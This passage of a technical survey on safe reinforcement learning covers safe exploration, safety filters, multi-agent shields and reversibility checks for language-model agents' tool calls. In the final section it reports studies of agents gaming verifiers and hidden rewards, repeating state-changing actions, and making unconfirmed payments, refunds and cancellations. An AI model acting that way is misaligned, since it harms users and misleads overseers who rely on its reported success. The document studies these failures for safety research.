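The robot's safety depends on the length scale. If the ice varies over 5 metres instead of 10, the bound at 10 metres should have been 1.4 after the first reading, not 8.1. The robot would have walked onto ice it knew almost nothing about, and might have fallen through.

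A margin of two standard deviations also covers only one point at a time. The theorem that Vignola and colleagues use has a wider margin so that, with a chosen probability, the bounds hold at every point throughout learning. To calculate this margin, the designer needs to know a limit on how irregular the unknown function can be.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines this idea with returnability. A place counts as safe only if the agent can reach it and get back to the region it already considered safe. Of the safe places where a measurement might enlarge that region, the agent goes to the one it is least certain about. On the lake, this would probably be a spot near the far edge of the safe ice.

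However, the safe region can only grow outwards from where it began. If a strip of thin ice separates the robot from a thick sheet that would make an excellent route, the robot will never use that sheet. Vignola and colleagues therefore promise a nearly optimal result only among policies that the agent can reach from its starting policies through a continuous series of safe ones.

Their own method is for an agent that doesn't know exactly how its actions affect its state. In simulated tests, the program drew 30 plausible models of the world from a Gaussian process and looked for plans whose expected penalty stayed within a set limit in all 30. The agent stayed within the limit while learning to swing up a pendulum, but a version that planned with only the average model exceeded it.

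They also trained a real remote-controlled car to drive round an obstacle of tyres. Its observations had 45 dimensions, too many for a Gaussian process to handle easily, so they used a group of neural networks, to which the proof doesn't apply. The car began with 25,000 recorded steps of cautious driving and stayed within its budget over 75 episodes of learning. That budget limited the energy lost in collisions, so the car could touch the tyres lightly and still count as safe.

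### Learning behind a filter or a fallback

Knowledge of which actions are unsafe can also come as a finished program, a safety filter, which lets an agent try any action safely during training. In 2025, Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action and no others, does not reduce the agent's final performance. Many researchers had assumed that the filter's interventions would limit what the agent could eventually achieve.

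Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the action that such a filter carries out when the agent proposes $a$. Then

$$\max_{a}\Big[r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\Big] = \max_{a \text{ safe}}\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\Big]$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows the action actually carried out. The left side is the best the agent can do through the filter, and the right side is the best that any safe agent can do. They are equal because the filter's outputs are exactly the safe actions. An agent that learns to act optimally behind the filter has therefore also found the best safe behaviour.

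The theorem has several conditions:

- The filter must be perfect. If it also blocks a safe shortcut, the agent can never learn to use it.
- Training must start in the safe set.
- The transition probabilities and rewards must stay the same over time, and the rewards must be bounded.
- The filter must remain in place after training, since the agent may still propose unsafe actions.
- The learning algorithm must converge. The theorem doesn't say how long this takes.

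Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters in Safety Gymnasium, where a simulated car had to reach a goal among pillars or drive in circles between walls. The first filter simulated each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could come to rest safely. It had no violations in five training runs on each task. The second filter used a learned safety value and allowed some violations, but fewer than the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues or an ordinary learner whose episodes ended at each violation. Both filters achieved a final reward at least as high as those two alternatives.

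Those counts cover 100,000 training steps on the first task and 150,000 on the second. They exclude any failures while the fallback policy trained for 2 million steps in the simulator beforehand. Without a simulator, any such failures would have been crashes of a real car. The first filter also depends on a car being safe when stationary, which isn't true of a helicopter in the air.

Training can also fail to converge. In the experiments of *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), a safe controller overrode one learner so often that the learner's training gradually diverged. The paper's explanation is that the data jumped back and forth between the learner's behaviour and the controller's, which made it hard for a neural network to fit. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes convergence, but engineers can't assume that training will converge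 in practice.

In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) train agents to learn the task and the safety value together, so they don't need a ready-made filter. They report almost no violations in tests of the finished agents. Those tests give little evidence about violations during training, when the agent has to learn from data which states are unsafe.

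A fallback can be useful even if it is far from perfect. The method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a cautious policy from a simulator or old records as its fallback. Before each action, the program adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of what the rest of the run would cost if the fallback took over after that action. If the sum reaches the budget, the fallback takes over at once. For example, if the budget is 25, the cost so far is 10 and there is no discounting, the agent may take an action with an estimate of 12 but not one with an estimate of 16. The program raises the estimate wherever the agent's model is uncertain, so the agent gains more freedom as it learns.

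The agent plans in a learned model, where each imagined run ends as soon as the fallback would step in, and the agent then receives only the reward the fallback could be expected to earn. This encourages the agent to look for better behaviour that doesn't trigger the fallback. The guarantee holds only if the fallback stays within budget in every world that fits the prior data. In five tasks set in worlds that differed from the fallback's training world, the agent stayed within budget throughout learning. On a real race car, it eventually earned about twice as much reward as the fallback.

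### Letting a simulator or a person take the consequences

Mistakes that an agent makes in a simulator harm nobody. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compared training in a learned simulator with training directly in the environment, using a driving task where the car should stay off the grass. The agents in the learned simulator entered no unsafe states during training, because they never acted in the environment. The agent that trained directly spent about 50,000 steps on the grass, but it was pursuing only its reward and had no instruction to avoid the grass.

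A learned simulator needs data, so somebody has to gather enough real-world experience without causing the accidents the simulator is meant to prevent. The simulator may also be wrong about situations the data don't cover, in which case the agent makes its first mistakes in those situations in the real world.

Software agents can practise in a sandbox, an environment with no connection to real systems. The sandbox keeps an agent's errors from affecting those systems only while it stays isolated, so its boundary needs testing as thoroughly as the agent does.

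A person can also watch the agent and block dangerous actions, using knowledge that is hard to write down. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a robot that should avoid hitting itself, except when it is clapping. But people are slow. If someone judged one action per second, the 2 million steps that Oh and colleagues needed for their fallback policy would take 23 days without a break. A person can realistically supervise only the early stages, or only the actions that a program flags as doubtful. They also can't block harm they don't foresee.

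### Several learners at once

All these methods are harder to apply when other agents are learning too, because each agent's environment changes as the others change their behaviour. Suppose two warehouse robots use the same blind corner. The first learns that it can take the corner fast, because the second always waits. The second learns that the corner is usually clear by the time it arrives, so it stops waiting. Both lessons were correct when the robots learned them, but together they lead to a crash.

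An old measurement of the ice still helps the robot on the lake, but an old observation of another learner may be misleading because that learner may have changed since. The theorem of Oh and colleagues also requires fixed transition probabilities, and this condition no longer holds. A filter that accounts for everything the other robot could do would still prevent crashes, but the agent might never settle on the best safe policy.

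Budgets fail in a similar way. Suppose each robot has 5 points left in its budget for collisions, and a collision counts against both. Each robot calculates that driving faster would use 3 points of both budgets if the other kept its present speed. Either robot could speed up alone and leave both within budget, but if both speed up, each uses about 6 points and goes over.

Multi-agent constrained policy optimisation extends the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues to a team by having the agents take turns:

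1. A central program collects data while the whole team follows its current policies.
2. It puts the agents in a random order.
3. The first agent changes its policy to increase the team's reward within the cost limits. It keeps the change small enough to leave room in the other agents' budgets.
4. Each later agent does the same, but its estimates include the changes that the earlier ones have just made.

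In the example, the first robot speeds up and uses 3 of the 5 points. The second finds that only 2 points remain and speeds up less or not at all.

The method assumes that all the agents share one reward and that the central program has access to the whole state and every agent's actions during training. The designer gives each agent its own costs, which depend on the state and on that agent's own action. To protect a well that runs dry if two robots use it, the designer would therefore have to base the cost on the state of the well, because a cost based on each robot's own water use would miss their joint effect. As with a single agent, the limits apply to expected cost, and the practical version of the method only approximates the one in the proof.

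It also assumes that nobody outside the team is learning. Delivery robots from two rival companies share neither a reward nor a central program, so they couldn't take turns in this way. Pedestrians may also learn that the robots always stop for them and begin to step out without looking. A braking distance that was safe during training may then be too long.

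## Blocking unsafe joint actions

When several agents share a space, a program can check their proposed actions together and block combinations that would cause harm. The program is called a shield if engineers compute it from a formal rule and a finite model of the world.

### A shield for one robot

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains how to compute a shield for a single agent. Suppose a robot has to cross a one-lane bridge that a tram also uses. The robot spends two steps on the bridge, and the tram comes into sight three steps before it reaches the bridge.

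1. The designer writes a rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds at every moment or at the next one. Here the rule is $\square\,\neg(\text{robot on bridge} \wedge \text{tram on bridge})$, where $\square$ means "always".
2. The designer supplies a coarse model with a finite number of states. It needs to record only where the robot is and how far away the tram is.
3. A program treats the situation as a game in which the world moves the tram and the robot chooses its own actions. Working backwards from the crashes, it finds the safe set.
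4. For each state in the safe set, the program lists the actions that keep the robot in the set, whatever the world does.

If the tram is out of sight or three steps away, the list contains "go" and "wait". If the tram is two steps away, the list contains only "wait", because the tram would reach the robot halfway across.

Like other safety filters, the shield can give the agent this list before it chooses an action, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. It works with any learning algorithm because it deals only with the actions the algorithm outputs.

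### Two robots at the bridge

Now replace the tram with a second robot, and let the two arrive at opposite ends at the same moment.

| | East robot waits | East robot goes |
|---|---|---|
| **West robot waits** | safe | safe |
| **West robot goes** | safe | crash |

A central shield that sees both choices can allow all three safe combinations. Suppose instead that each robot has its own list of allowed actions and the robots can't communicate. If both lists contain "go", the robots may crash, so only one list can contain it. The best pair of lists lets the west robot go or wait and makes the east robot wait. This allows two of the three safe combinations, and the east robot has to wait even when the west robot doesn't want to cross.

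Two other rules for blocking actions give worse results. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) uses an equivalent example to show that if each robot may take any action that is safe in combination with at least one action by the other, they may both go and crash. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) considers the opposite rule, which allows an action only if it is safe whatever the other robot does. Both robots then wait forever.

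A 2022 method by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis splits a central shield more carefully. It starts from one safe combination, such as both robots waiting, and adds actions to the lists as long as every resulting combination is safe. If it adds "go" for the west robot, it can't also add it for the east one.

The loss grows with the number of robots. If ten robots arrive at a junction that holds only one, eleven combinations are safe, one where every robot waits and ten where exactly one goes. Separate lists can still allow only two of these, because only one robot's list can contain "go".

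### One shield or several

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) tested two designs that keep all three combinations by having robots report their intentions. In the centralised design, every robot sends its proposed action to one shield. If the combination is unsafe, the shield changes as few robots' actions as possible and penalises those robots so that they learn to propose something else.

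The factored design divides the map into areas, each with its own shield. The bridge would have one shield, and the road at each end would have another. To drive onto the bridge, a robot sends a request to leave the road's shield and join the bridge's, and both shields must approve it. If the bridge's shield rejects the request, the robot stays where it is. The road's shield keeps other robots out of that space in case this happens. The design requires a default action that is always safe. A wheeled robot has one because it can stop, but an aeroplane doesn't.

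If the model is right, both designs guarantee that the robots never break the rule, during training or afterwards. In tests with two robots on four small maps, one learning algorithm without a shield still had collisions on every map after 1,000 training episodes, but had none with either shield. With the central shield, the robots also reached their targets in fewer steps on three of the four maps. Larger penalties for collisions were a poor substitute, because on two maps robots that learned independently stopped going to their targets when the penalty was high.

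The computation needed for a central shield grows exponentially with the number of robots, and on these maps ElSayed-Aly and colleagues couldn't compute one for more than two. They tested the factored design with four robots in two other layouts. Without a shield, there were on average 207 collisions over 20,000 training episodes in one layout and 14,419 in the other. With the shield, there were none in either layout, but the robots earned less reward in the second.

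Brorholt and colleagues object that the factored design saves work only if few agents meet in one area. If twenty robots queue at the same bridge, its shield has to account for all twenty. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead computes shields while the agents are running and merges the shields of agents that come close to one another. Brorholt and colleagues point out that these shields check only a fixed number of steps ahead and don't guarantee safety beyond that. A shield that checks three steps ahead could allow a speed from which the robot needs five steps to stop.

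### Promises instead of messages

Brorholt and colleagues remove the need for communication by having the designer decide in advance what each agent's shield must guarantee. Each shield enforces its own guarantee and may rely on the others'. If the east robot's shield guarantees that the east robot will wait, the west robot's shield can allow "go".

The guarantees must have a fixed order, and each agent may rely only on those that come before its own. Otherwise the west and east robots could both go, each assuming that the other will wait.

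The main example is a line of cars in which each car has to stay less than 200 metres behind the next without touching it. Only the rearmost car can guarantee this alone. If any other car is hit from behind, both cars stop, and the car that was hit can no longer keep up with the one in front. Shields for these cars become possible if we assume, for each car, that the one behind won't hit it.

The researchers tried to compute a central shield for three cars, two of them under its control, but stopped after 12 hours with less than 3 per cent done. With the maximum gap reduced to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full 200 metres, they computed one car's shield in 6.5 seconds and reused it for a line of ten cars. The shielded cars had no violations in the tests. The best policy from a standard learner without a shield kept smaller gaps,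 which was the goal of the task, but at the risk of a crash.

The method also worked for ten connected chemical tanks, where a tank could avoid running dry only if the tanks supplying it did too. In both cases, people had to write the guarantees by hand, and Brorholt and colleagues call finding them "an art".

Adalat and colleagues have a program search for the guarantees. They call a set of promises, one for each agent, a contract. The agents may rely on one another in a circle, because the program checks the whole contract at once:

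1. It checks that the promises together imply the team's safety rule.
2. It adds a monitor for each promise to the model of the world, and starts with every state in which no promise has been broken.
3. It removes any state in which no choice of separate action lists would keep the team among the remaining states. It repeats this until nothing changes.
4. It accepts the contract if the team's starting state is still there.

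Several contracts may pass. At the bridge, one makes the east robot wait and another makes the west robot wait. The agents find out during training which is more useful. They train under one contract for a few episodes, record the average reward, and then choose the contract $C$ with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_C + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log(1+N)}{N_C}}$$

where $\hat\mu_C$ is the contract's recent average reward, $N_C$ measures how much the team has used it recently, and $N$ is the total for all contracts. The second term favours contracts that the team has rarely tried. If most deliveries start in the west, the team will probably settle on the contract that makes the east robot wait. A poor choice costs reward but not safety, because every contract has passed the check and the team switches only between episodes.

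The agents have to agree on the current contract during training, but they don't need to communicate while acting if each can work out its own list from what it observes. A contract still gives each robot a separate list, so no contract allows all three combinations at once. Adalat and colleagues prove that the team can do as well as the best safe policy only if some contract in the collection permits that policy. For example, if the best safe policy has the robots take turns, some contract has to include those turns.

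They tested the method on six simulated tasks. In one, two agents stand on plates that hold doors open while a third runs through, and the rule is that the runner must always have a way back. Without promises, the runner's shield has to keep it out of the doorways, because the others might step off their plates. The runner can go through if a contract makes the others stay on their plates until it reaches the goal. In three of the tasks, including this one, ordinary separate shields couldn't enforce the chosen rule. In the other three, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with ordinary separate shields, and came close to a team under central control. The search considered up to 12,001 contracts for a task, even though each task had only two or three learning agents. There is little evidence yet about larger teams.

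### Robots that can't see each other

The robots at the bridge could see that both had arrived, but in fog each might have to choose without knowing whether the other was there. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) builds shields for agents that see only part of the world and can't communicate. Each agent's shield tracks every situation that fits what the agent has observed so far, and allows only actions that are safe in all of them.

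Memory can partly make up for what robots can't see. In one example, two robots see nothing useful, but both know where they started and can count steps. The designer writes down a safe sequence of positions, and each robot's shield follows its part. Robots could likewise cross the bridge in fog by keeping to a timetable.

Yang and Yoshida then tested two general shields on random 4-by-4 grids with nine obstacles. The agents chose at random among the actions the shield allowed. "No safe action" means the shield could not offer an agent any action that was certain to be safe.

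| Agents | How far they see | Shield | Collision | No safe action | All reach targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | none | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| 2 | 2 squares | cautious | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 2 squares | permissive | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 2 | 0 squares | permissive | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 3 | – | none | 97% | 0% | 3% |
| 3 | 1 square | permissive | 0% | 41% | 26% |
| 3 | 2 squares | permissive | 0% | 2% | 53% |

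The cautious shield often forced agents to stay where they were, so they rarely reached their destinations. The permissive shield worked well when the agents could see far enough. When they couldn't, it often had no safe actions left to allow. A real robot would still have to do something in that situation, although a simulation can end the run.

### When a third robot arrives

Engineers often simplify collision checking for a group of robots by checking each pair separately. Twenty robots form 190 pairs, and each pair is a small problem that a computer can solve exactly. But pairwise checks can miss collisions, as with the robot arms that checked their neighbours one at a time.

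Suppose one robot is in the middle of the bridge and a second is driving towards it from the west, too fast to stop. The first robot can escape to the east. If a third robot were coming from the east instead, the first could escape to the west. Each pair therefore passes the check. But if the second and third robots come at the same time, the first can't escape either way.

*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) explains that some states that are safe for every pair of robots are unsafe for the group. Engineers call these states a "leaky corner". Finding them without redoing the whole calculation for all the robots together is still an open problem. Collision-avoidance systems on airliners avoid the problem by assuming that no more than two aircraft are involved in any one conflict, and rely on earlier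 traffic planning to keep this true. Keeping it true is harder in dense traffic, such as air taxis.

Choi and colleagues use three layers:

1. During training, each agent learns to avoid coming close to several others at once. They calculate how close is too close from the equations of motion.
2. If an agent does get close to others, a program picks out the pair that most urgently needs correcting.
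3. A safety filter changes the agents' actions to keep that pair apart.

This reduced conflicts in simulated air-taxi traffic and in flights with small drones, without making journeys much longer. It makes leaky corners less likely but doesn't rule them out, since a correction for the most urgent pair can still push one of them towards a third agent. The first layer matters most in the bridge example, because it would keep the robot from driving onto the bridge while others were approaching from both ends.

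### Training with a filter and then removing it

A central filter also has to run quickly. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports that its filter took 16.9 milliseconds per step for 20 robots, a third of the time available, and needed every robot's position and proposed action. The paper's solution is to use the filter only during training.

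Switching the filter off after training doesn't work, because the robots may still propose unsafe actions. Robots trained behind the filter with a standard algorithm collided in 98 per cent of episodes when it was removed. Gadipudi and colleagues changed the training in two ways. The robots learn only from the actions that the filter carried out, not from the ones they proposed. The program also generates situations in which robots are about to collide, runs the filter on them, and trains the robots to imitate its output.

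What remains is a conditional guarantee. Let $h$ be the distance between a robot and an obstacle beyond what safety requires, including an extra margin $\rho$, so that a collision happens only if $h$ falls below $-\rho$. The filter made sure that $h$ never shrank faster than $\alpha h$ per second. Without the filter, the robot may exceed this rate by some amount $\nu$. If it starts in a safe state and $\nu$ is never more than $\bar\nu$, then at every later time

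$$h \ge -\frac{\bar\nu}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 2$ per second and an excess of at most 0.1 metres per second, the robot uses up at most 5 centimetres of its margin. Small errors therefore don't add up over time. But nobody can check $\nu$ in advance for every situation the robots will meet. Gadipudi and colleagues also bound the probability of a collision at any one step:

$$\Pr(\text{collision}) \le \frac{C\,\mathbb{E}[\nu^2]}{(\alpha\rho)^2}$$

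The average $\mathbb{E}[\nu^2]$ is over the training situations, and $C$ measures how much more often the robots meet any kind of situation in use than in training. If $C$ is 10, the margin is 10 centimetres and the typical excess is 0.01 metres per second, the bound is 2.5 per cent per step. The sum over 40 steps, or two seconds, is 100 per cent, which is no longer informative. The proof fully covers only robots that can change speed instantly. For robots that need time to accelerate, the researchers relied on tests.

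The test results were much better than these numbers. Policies that used only nearby observations had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes with one or three robots. One type of policy, trained with three robots, also had no collisions in teams of up to eight, but it collided in 3.3 per cent of episodes with twenty robots in random layouts. In 17 of 18 flights with real drones, every drone reached its goal without contact. This is strong evidence for small teams in familiar surroundings. However, even if all 1,800 episodes had used the same set-up, a true collision rate of one in 600 would still be plausible, whereas a correct shield allows no collisions.

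### A correct model, a written rule and full membership

All the guarantees for shields depend on the model. It can be coarse, but it has to include every real-world behavior that matters to the rule. If the model allows two steps for crossing the bridge and a robot needs three in the rain, the shield may let the other robot onto the bridge too early.

Someone also has to write the rule in advance. The bridge rule only forbids two robots from being on the bridge at once, so robots that wait forever and never cross still comply with it.

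The third assumption is that every agent is either under the shield or represented correctly in the shield's model. Suppose the west robot's shield allows it to go because the east robot has promised to wait. If a rival company replaces the east robot with one of its own, nothing makes the new robot wait, and the two may collide even though the shield allowed the west robot to go.

The west robot's owner can recompute the shield, treating the rival as a worst-case opponent. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this in a gridworld where an agent must reach a goal without an adversary catching it. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary. But this shield would let the west robot cross the bridge only when the rival was too far away to get onto it in time. A rival that noticed this could park at the entrance and keep the west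 robot waiting indefinitely.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) study whether an opponent can exploit a robot's caution in this way in *Turning Safety into Competence*. Two four-legged robots race to reach each other's end of a small field, and a robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses immediately. Each robot learns to play with a safety filter designed for a worst-case opponent. The researchers prove that, with perfect filters, if neither robot can gain by changing its policy in the filtered game, then neither can gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game.

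The proof covers only opponents that also restrict themselves to safe actions, so it doesn't guarantee the west robot's safety against a rival willing to risk a crash. In simulation, the method won more often than eight other ways of training safe robots, and the researchers also tested it on a real robot against a human opponent. The game discourages reckless play by blaming a collision on whichever robot was closing in faster. Two companies could agree on a similar rule for the bridge, such as blaming whoever enters second, but it would deter a reckless owner only if someone could make that owner pay.

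## Checking the tool calls of language-model agents

A shield needs a finite model of its world, and nobody has one for a company's email, bank accounts and databases. A language-model agent acts on these systems through tool calls. It writes the name of a program and its inputs, such as "send email" with an address and a message, and the surrounding software runs the program. The number of possible messages is practically unlimited, so a designer can't list the states they might lead to, and there is often no simulator for testing a message first.

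However, tools come with written documentation, which a language model can read. A programmer can also intercept every call, since nothing happens until the software runs it. Some checks use the documentation to decide whether anyone could undo the call. Others ask a model to predict what the call will lead to. (A third option is to have reviewers score each call, as in the self-adjusting penalty of Overman and Bayati.)

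### Tests that miss side effects

Developers usually measure agents on benchmarks, where a program called a verifier checks whether the agent completed each task. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) tested whether the verifiers in these two benchmarks detect unrequested changes. Agents use simulated everyday apps in AppWorld, and in WorkArena they fill in forms and order items on ServiceNow, a platform for business software. Abrich took correct runs, altered each one by hand, confirmed from the stored data what had changed, and then ran the verifier on the result.

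One AppWorld task is to request money from three coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. A run that sends one of the requests twice still passes, because the verifier matches the new requests to the expected ones by recipient and doesn't count them. Abrich repeated the last change in correct runs of 48 tasks, built from 16 templates. The repetition added entries to the database in five templates, and the verifier missed the extra entries in two of them, the dinner task and a task about queueing songs. A rule that counted the new entries rejected all six faulty runs and accepted all six correct ones.

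WorkArena has a safeguard against unrequested changes, but it often fails. A script in the web page sets a flag when the agent fills in a field outside its task. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When the verifier ran once after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which an extra field had a value. When it ran after every field, it still passed all eight runs in which the agent filled in an extra text or reference field last. Storing the flag outside the page fixed this in every run tested.

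By contrast, the verifiers rejected every altered run whose result was incomplete or wrong. They were much more reliable at checking that the requested change had happened than at checking that nothing else had changed. Abrich wrote the alterations after reading the verifiers' code, so the results show that the gaps exist but not how often agents make changes that the verifiers miss.

The gaps also matter for training, because developers use the same verdicts as rewards. Abrich found three published training methods that would fully reward a run with the duplicate payment request, so they wouldn't discourage the duplicate. In AppWorld's published test runs from 2024, agents made the same call twice in 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request, although all 29 failed their tests. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a later study in which leading models repeated a change in 56 to 74 per cent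 of cases where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice.

A language model that reads the record of a run is not yet a good substitute for a verifier. Abrich cites a test in which the model that was best at recognising harmful side effects found them in only 24 per cent of the runs that had them.

### Language models and the box in the corner

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models the old box-pushing test, presented as a grid of text symbols. As before, the hidden score is the visible score minus up to 10 points for leaving the box in a bad place. The table shows averages over 100 episodes.

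| Model | Visible score | Hidden score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.4 | 28.5 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.2 | 34.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 42.4 | 34.1 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 32.3 | 22.8 | 9.5 |

Çağatan and Zhao don't treat these differences as large, and they found bigger ones in other gridworlds. But the deduction can't exceed 10 points per episode, so even GPT-5-mini's average deduction of 6.4 means it left the box in a bad place in at least 64 per cent of its episodes, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking did so in at least 95 per cent.

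The prompt contained only the grid, the agent's identity and the available moves. It didn't mention the goal or suggest that the box mattered. The test therefore shows what the models do by default, not whether they could keep the box out of the corner if someone asked. The newest models tested date from 2025.

### Can anyone undo the call?

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes:

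| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
| Compensable | No exact undo, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee |
| Irreversible | No remedy, or only one that costs too much | Deleting the only copy of some data |

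Kovalenko and Redchych call an action idempotent, as programmers normally do, if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. They record this separately from how easily someone can correct the action. Creating a calendar event, for example, is easy to correct because the agent can delete the event, but it is not idempotent because repeating the call creates a second event.

Zhai and colleagues designed their classes of actions for users who change their minds while an agent is working. When a new instruction arrives, their program looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with it. The program goes back to just before that action, undoes or compensates for what it can, and continues from there. In tests with simulated tools, this gave results about as good as those from starting over, and the agent threw away 14.6 times fewer steps.

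The classes also help to decide what to check before acting. Better planning can reduce wasted work, but it can't undo an action such as sending an email. An agent that collects information and prepares drafts first, and leaves payments and messages until the end, can therefore adapt easily to a correction for most of the task. Zhai and colleagues summarise this adaptability as the share of available tools that are idempotent or reversible. If six of an agent's eight tools are in these classes, the share is 0.75. This number is known before the task begins, but it doesn't account for how often the agent will use the other two tools.

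It isn't always clear which class a call belongs to. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, whereas Kovalenko and Redchych label it destructive. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, but not if it contained a password. The right class therefore depends on the message, but a label on the email tool is the same for every message.

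### Booking, paying and emailing

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, turn reversibility into a score between 0 and 1. A person first writes down how each tool's effect could be reversed, with a weight $w$ for how confident they are in that entry. Before the agent makes a call that changes something, the program searches these entries for a way back and scores each step:

| What the entry says | Score |
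|---|---|
| Another tool reverses the effect exactly | $w$ |
| The effect can be reversed while some condition holds | $w$ if it holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool reverses it at a cost $w_{\text{loss}}$ | $w(1 - w_{\text{loss}})$ |
| The call uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| The call reaches someone or something outside the system | 0 |

The program gives a sequence of calls the score of its lowest-scoring step. It vetoes the sequence if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no way to undo the sequence completely.

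Suppose an agent wants to book a meeting room, pay a deposit and email the guests, with the following invented entries:

1. The agent can cancel the room until Friday, with a weight of 0.99. Today is Wednesday, so booking scores 0.99.
2. The agent can get the deposit back for a fee. With a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, paying scores $0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.855$.
3. The email reaches people outside the system, so it scores 0.

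Booking and paying together score 0.855, which is enough to pass. Adding the email brings the score down to 0, and the program refuses the sequence. If the agent instead saves the email as a draft, which it can delete, the draft scores 1 and the sequence passes with 0.855. On Saturday the sequence would fail even without the email, because the agent could no longer cancel the room.

The rule doesn't add up losses, so ten deposits with ten cancellation fees score 0.855, the same as one deposit with one fee. POLAR calculates a running total of losses, but uses it only to choose among undo options that have already passed the rule.

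Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. They ran each model about 150 times in each setting and measured the average task reward, from 0 to 1. POLAR raised the reward in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. It helped most with the airline, where the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18. The two strongest models did worse there, and at the retailer they lost 0.21 and 0.24.

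The retailer's results probably suffered because POLAR often blocked returns or exchanges of items that had already arrived. Customers may be entitled to such returns even if they are hard to reverse. A reversibility score doesn't measure whether the user wants the action.

It is also unclear whether the scoring itself produced the gains in the airline tests. Kang and colleagues tried a version that recognised only exact reversals. No airline tool has an exact reversal, so this version vetoed nearly every change. It raised one small model's reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method in the same tests. A weak agent may do better when something stops it from making changes. The tests also didn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented or check that its ways of undoing changes would have worked.

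POLAR can ask the user for confirmation instead of refusing, which would suit the retailer better. Kang and colleagues don't report reliable results for this version.

### A safe default and a budget

A check that compares each tool call with doing nothing will rate every email harshly. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, suggests comparing the call with a less committing action that serves the same purpose. This safe default is saving a draft instead of sending an email, or preparing a payment for someone to approve instead of paying an invoice. The contract fixes these defaults in advance so that the agent's operator can't choose a baseline that makes an action look harmless.

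A call's added risk is the risk of carrying it out minus the risk of its safe default. The agent starts with a risk budget, and the program runs a call only if a cautious estimate of its added risk fits within what is left. With a budget of 10, for example, a payment with an estimated added risk of 6 leaves 4. A second such payment would exceed that, so the program blocks it, saves it for approval or asks a person. If the estimates are high enough, the total added risk can't exceed the budget.

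Chen also deals with agents that split a large action into small ones. Let $E$ be the amount the agent has already committed and $\Delta$ the amount it wants to add. The charge is

$$\Phi(E + \Delta) - \Phi(E)$$

where $\Phi$ is a rising function with $\Phi(0) = 0$. Take $\Phi(E) = (E/100)^2$. A single payment of 1,000 dollars has a charge of 100. Ten payments of 100 dollars have charges of 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, which also add up to 100. This would correct POLAR's equal treatment of one deposit and ten. But Chen's paper is purely theoretical, and someone still has to estimate the risk of each call.

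### Teaching a model what its tools do

Checks based on labels depend on someone supplying them. In the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools, a tool's provider can label it as read-only, destructive, idempotent or able to reach outside systems. According to Kovalenko and Redchych, these labels are advisory under the protocol's specification, so neither the model nor the software has to act on them. They also cite a survey of 98,291 registered tools in which the labels were common but too coarse to show what a call would do.

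Kovalenko and Redchych tried to train small models to behave as if they understood such labels. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on correct examples from a simulated office and put five rules in its instructions: ask before doing anything irreversible, never repeat an action that creates, sends or pays, read current data before changing it, ask for missing information, and don't call tools unnecessarily. Their verifier replayed each run and failed it if the agent broke a safety rule or changed anything outside the task.

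The share of new office-tool tasks that the model completed rose from 53 to 99 per cent. On tasks with an online shop's tools, which it had never seen, completion rose from 74 to 83 per cent, but the number of payments, cancellations and refunds it made without the user's confirmation rose from 7 to 24 over 547 tasks. Three other small models showed the same pattern, with unconfirmed actions rising from 1 to 45, 2 to 6 and 2 to 39.

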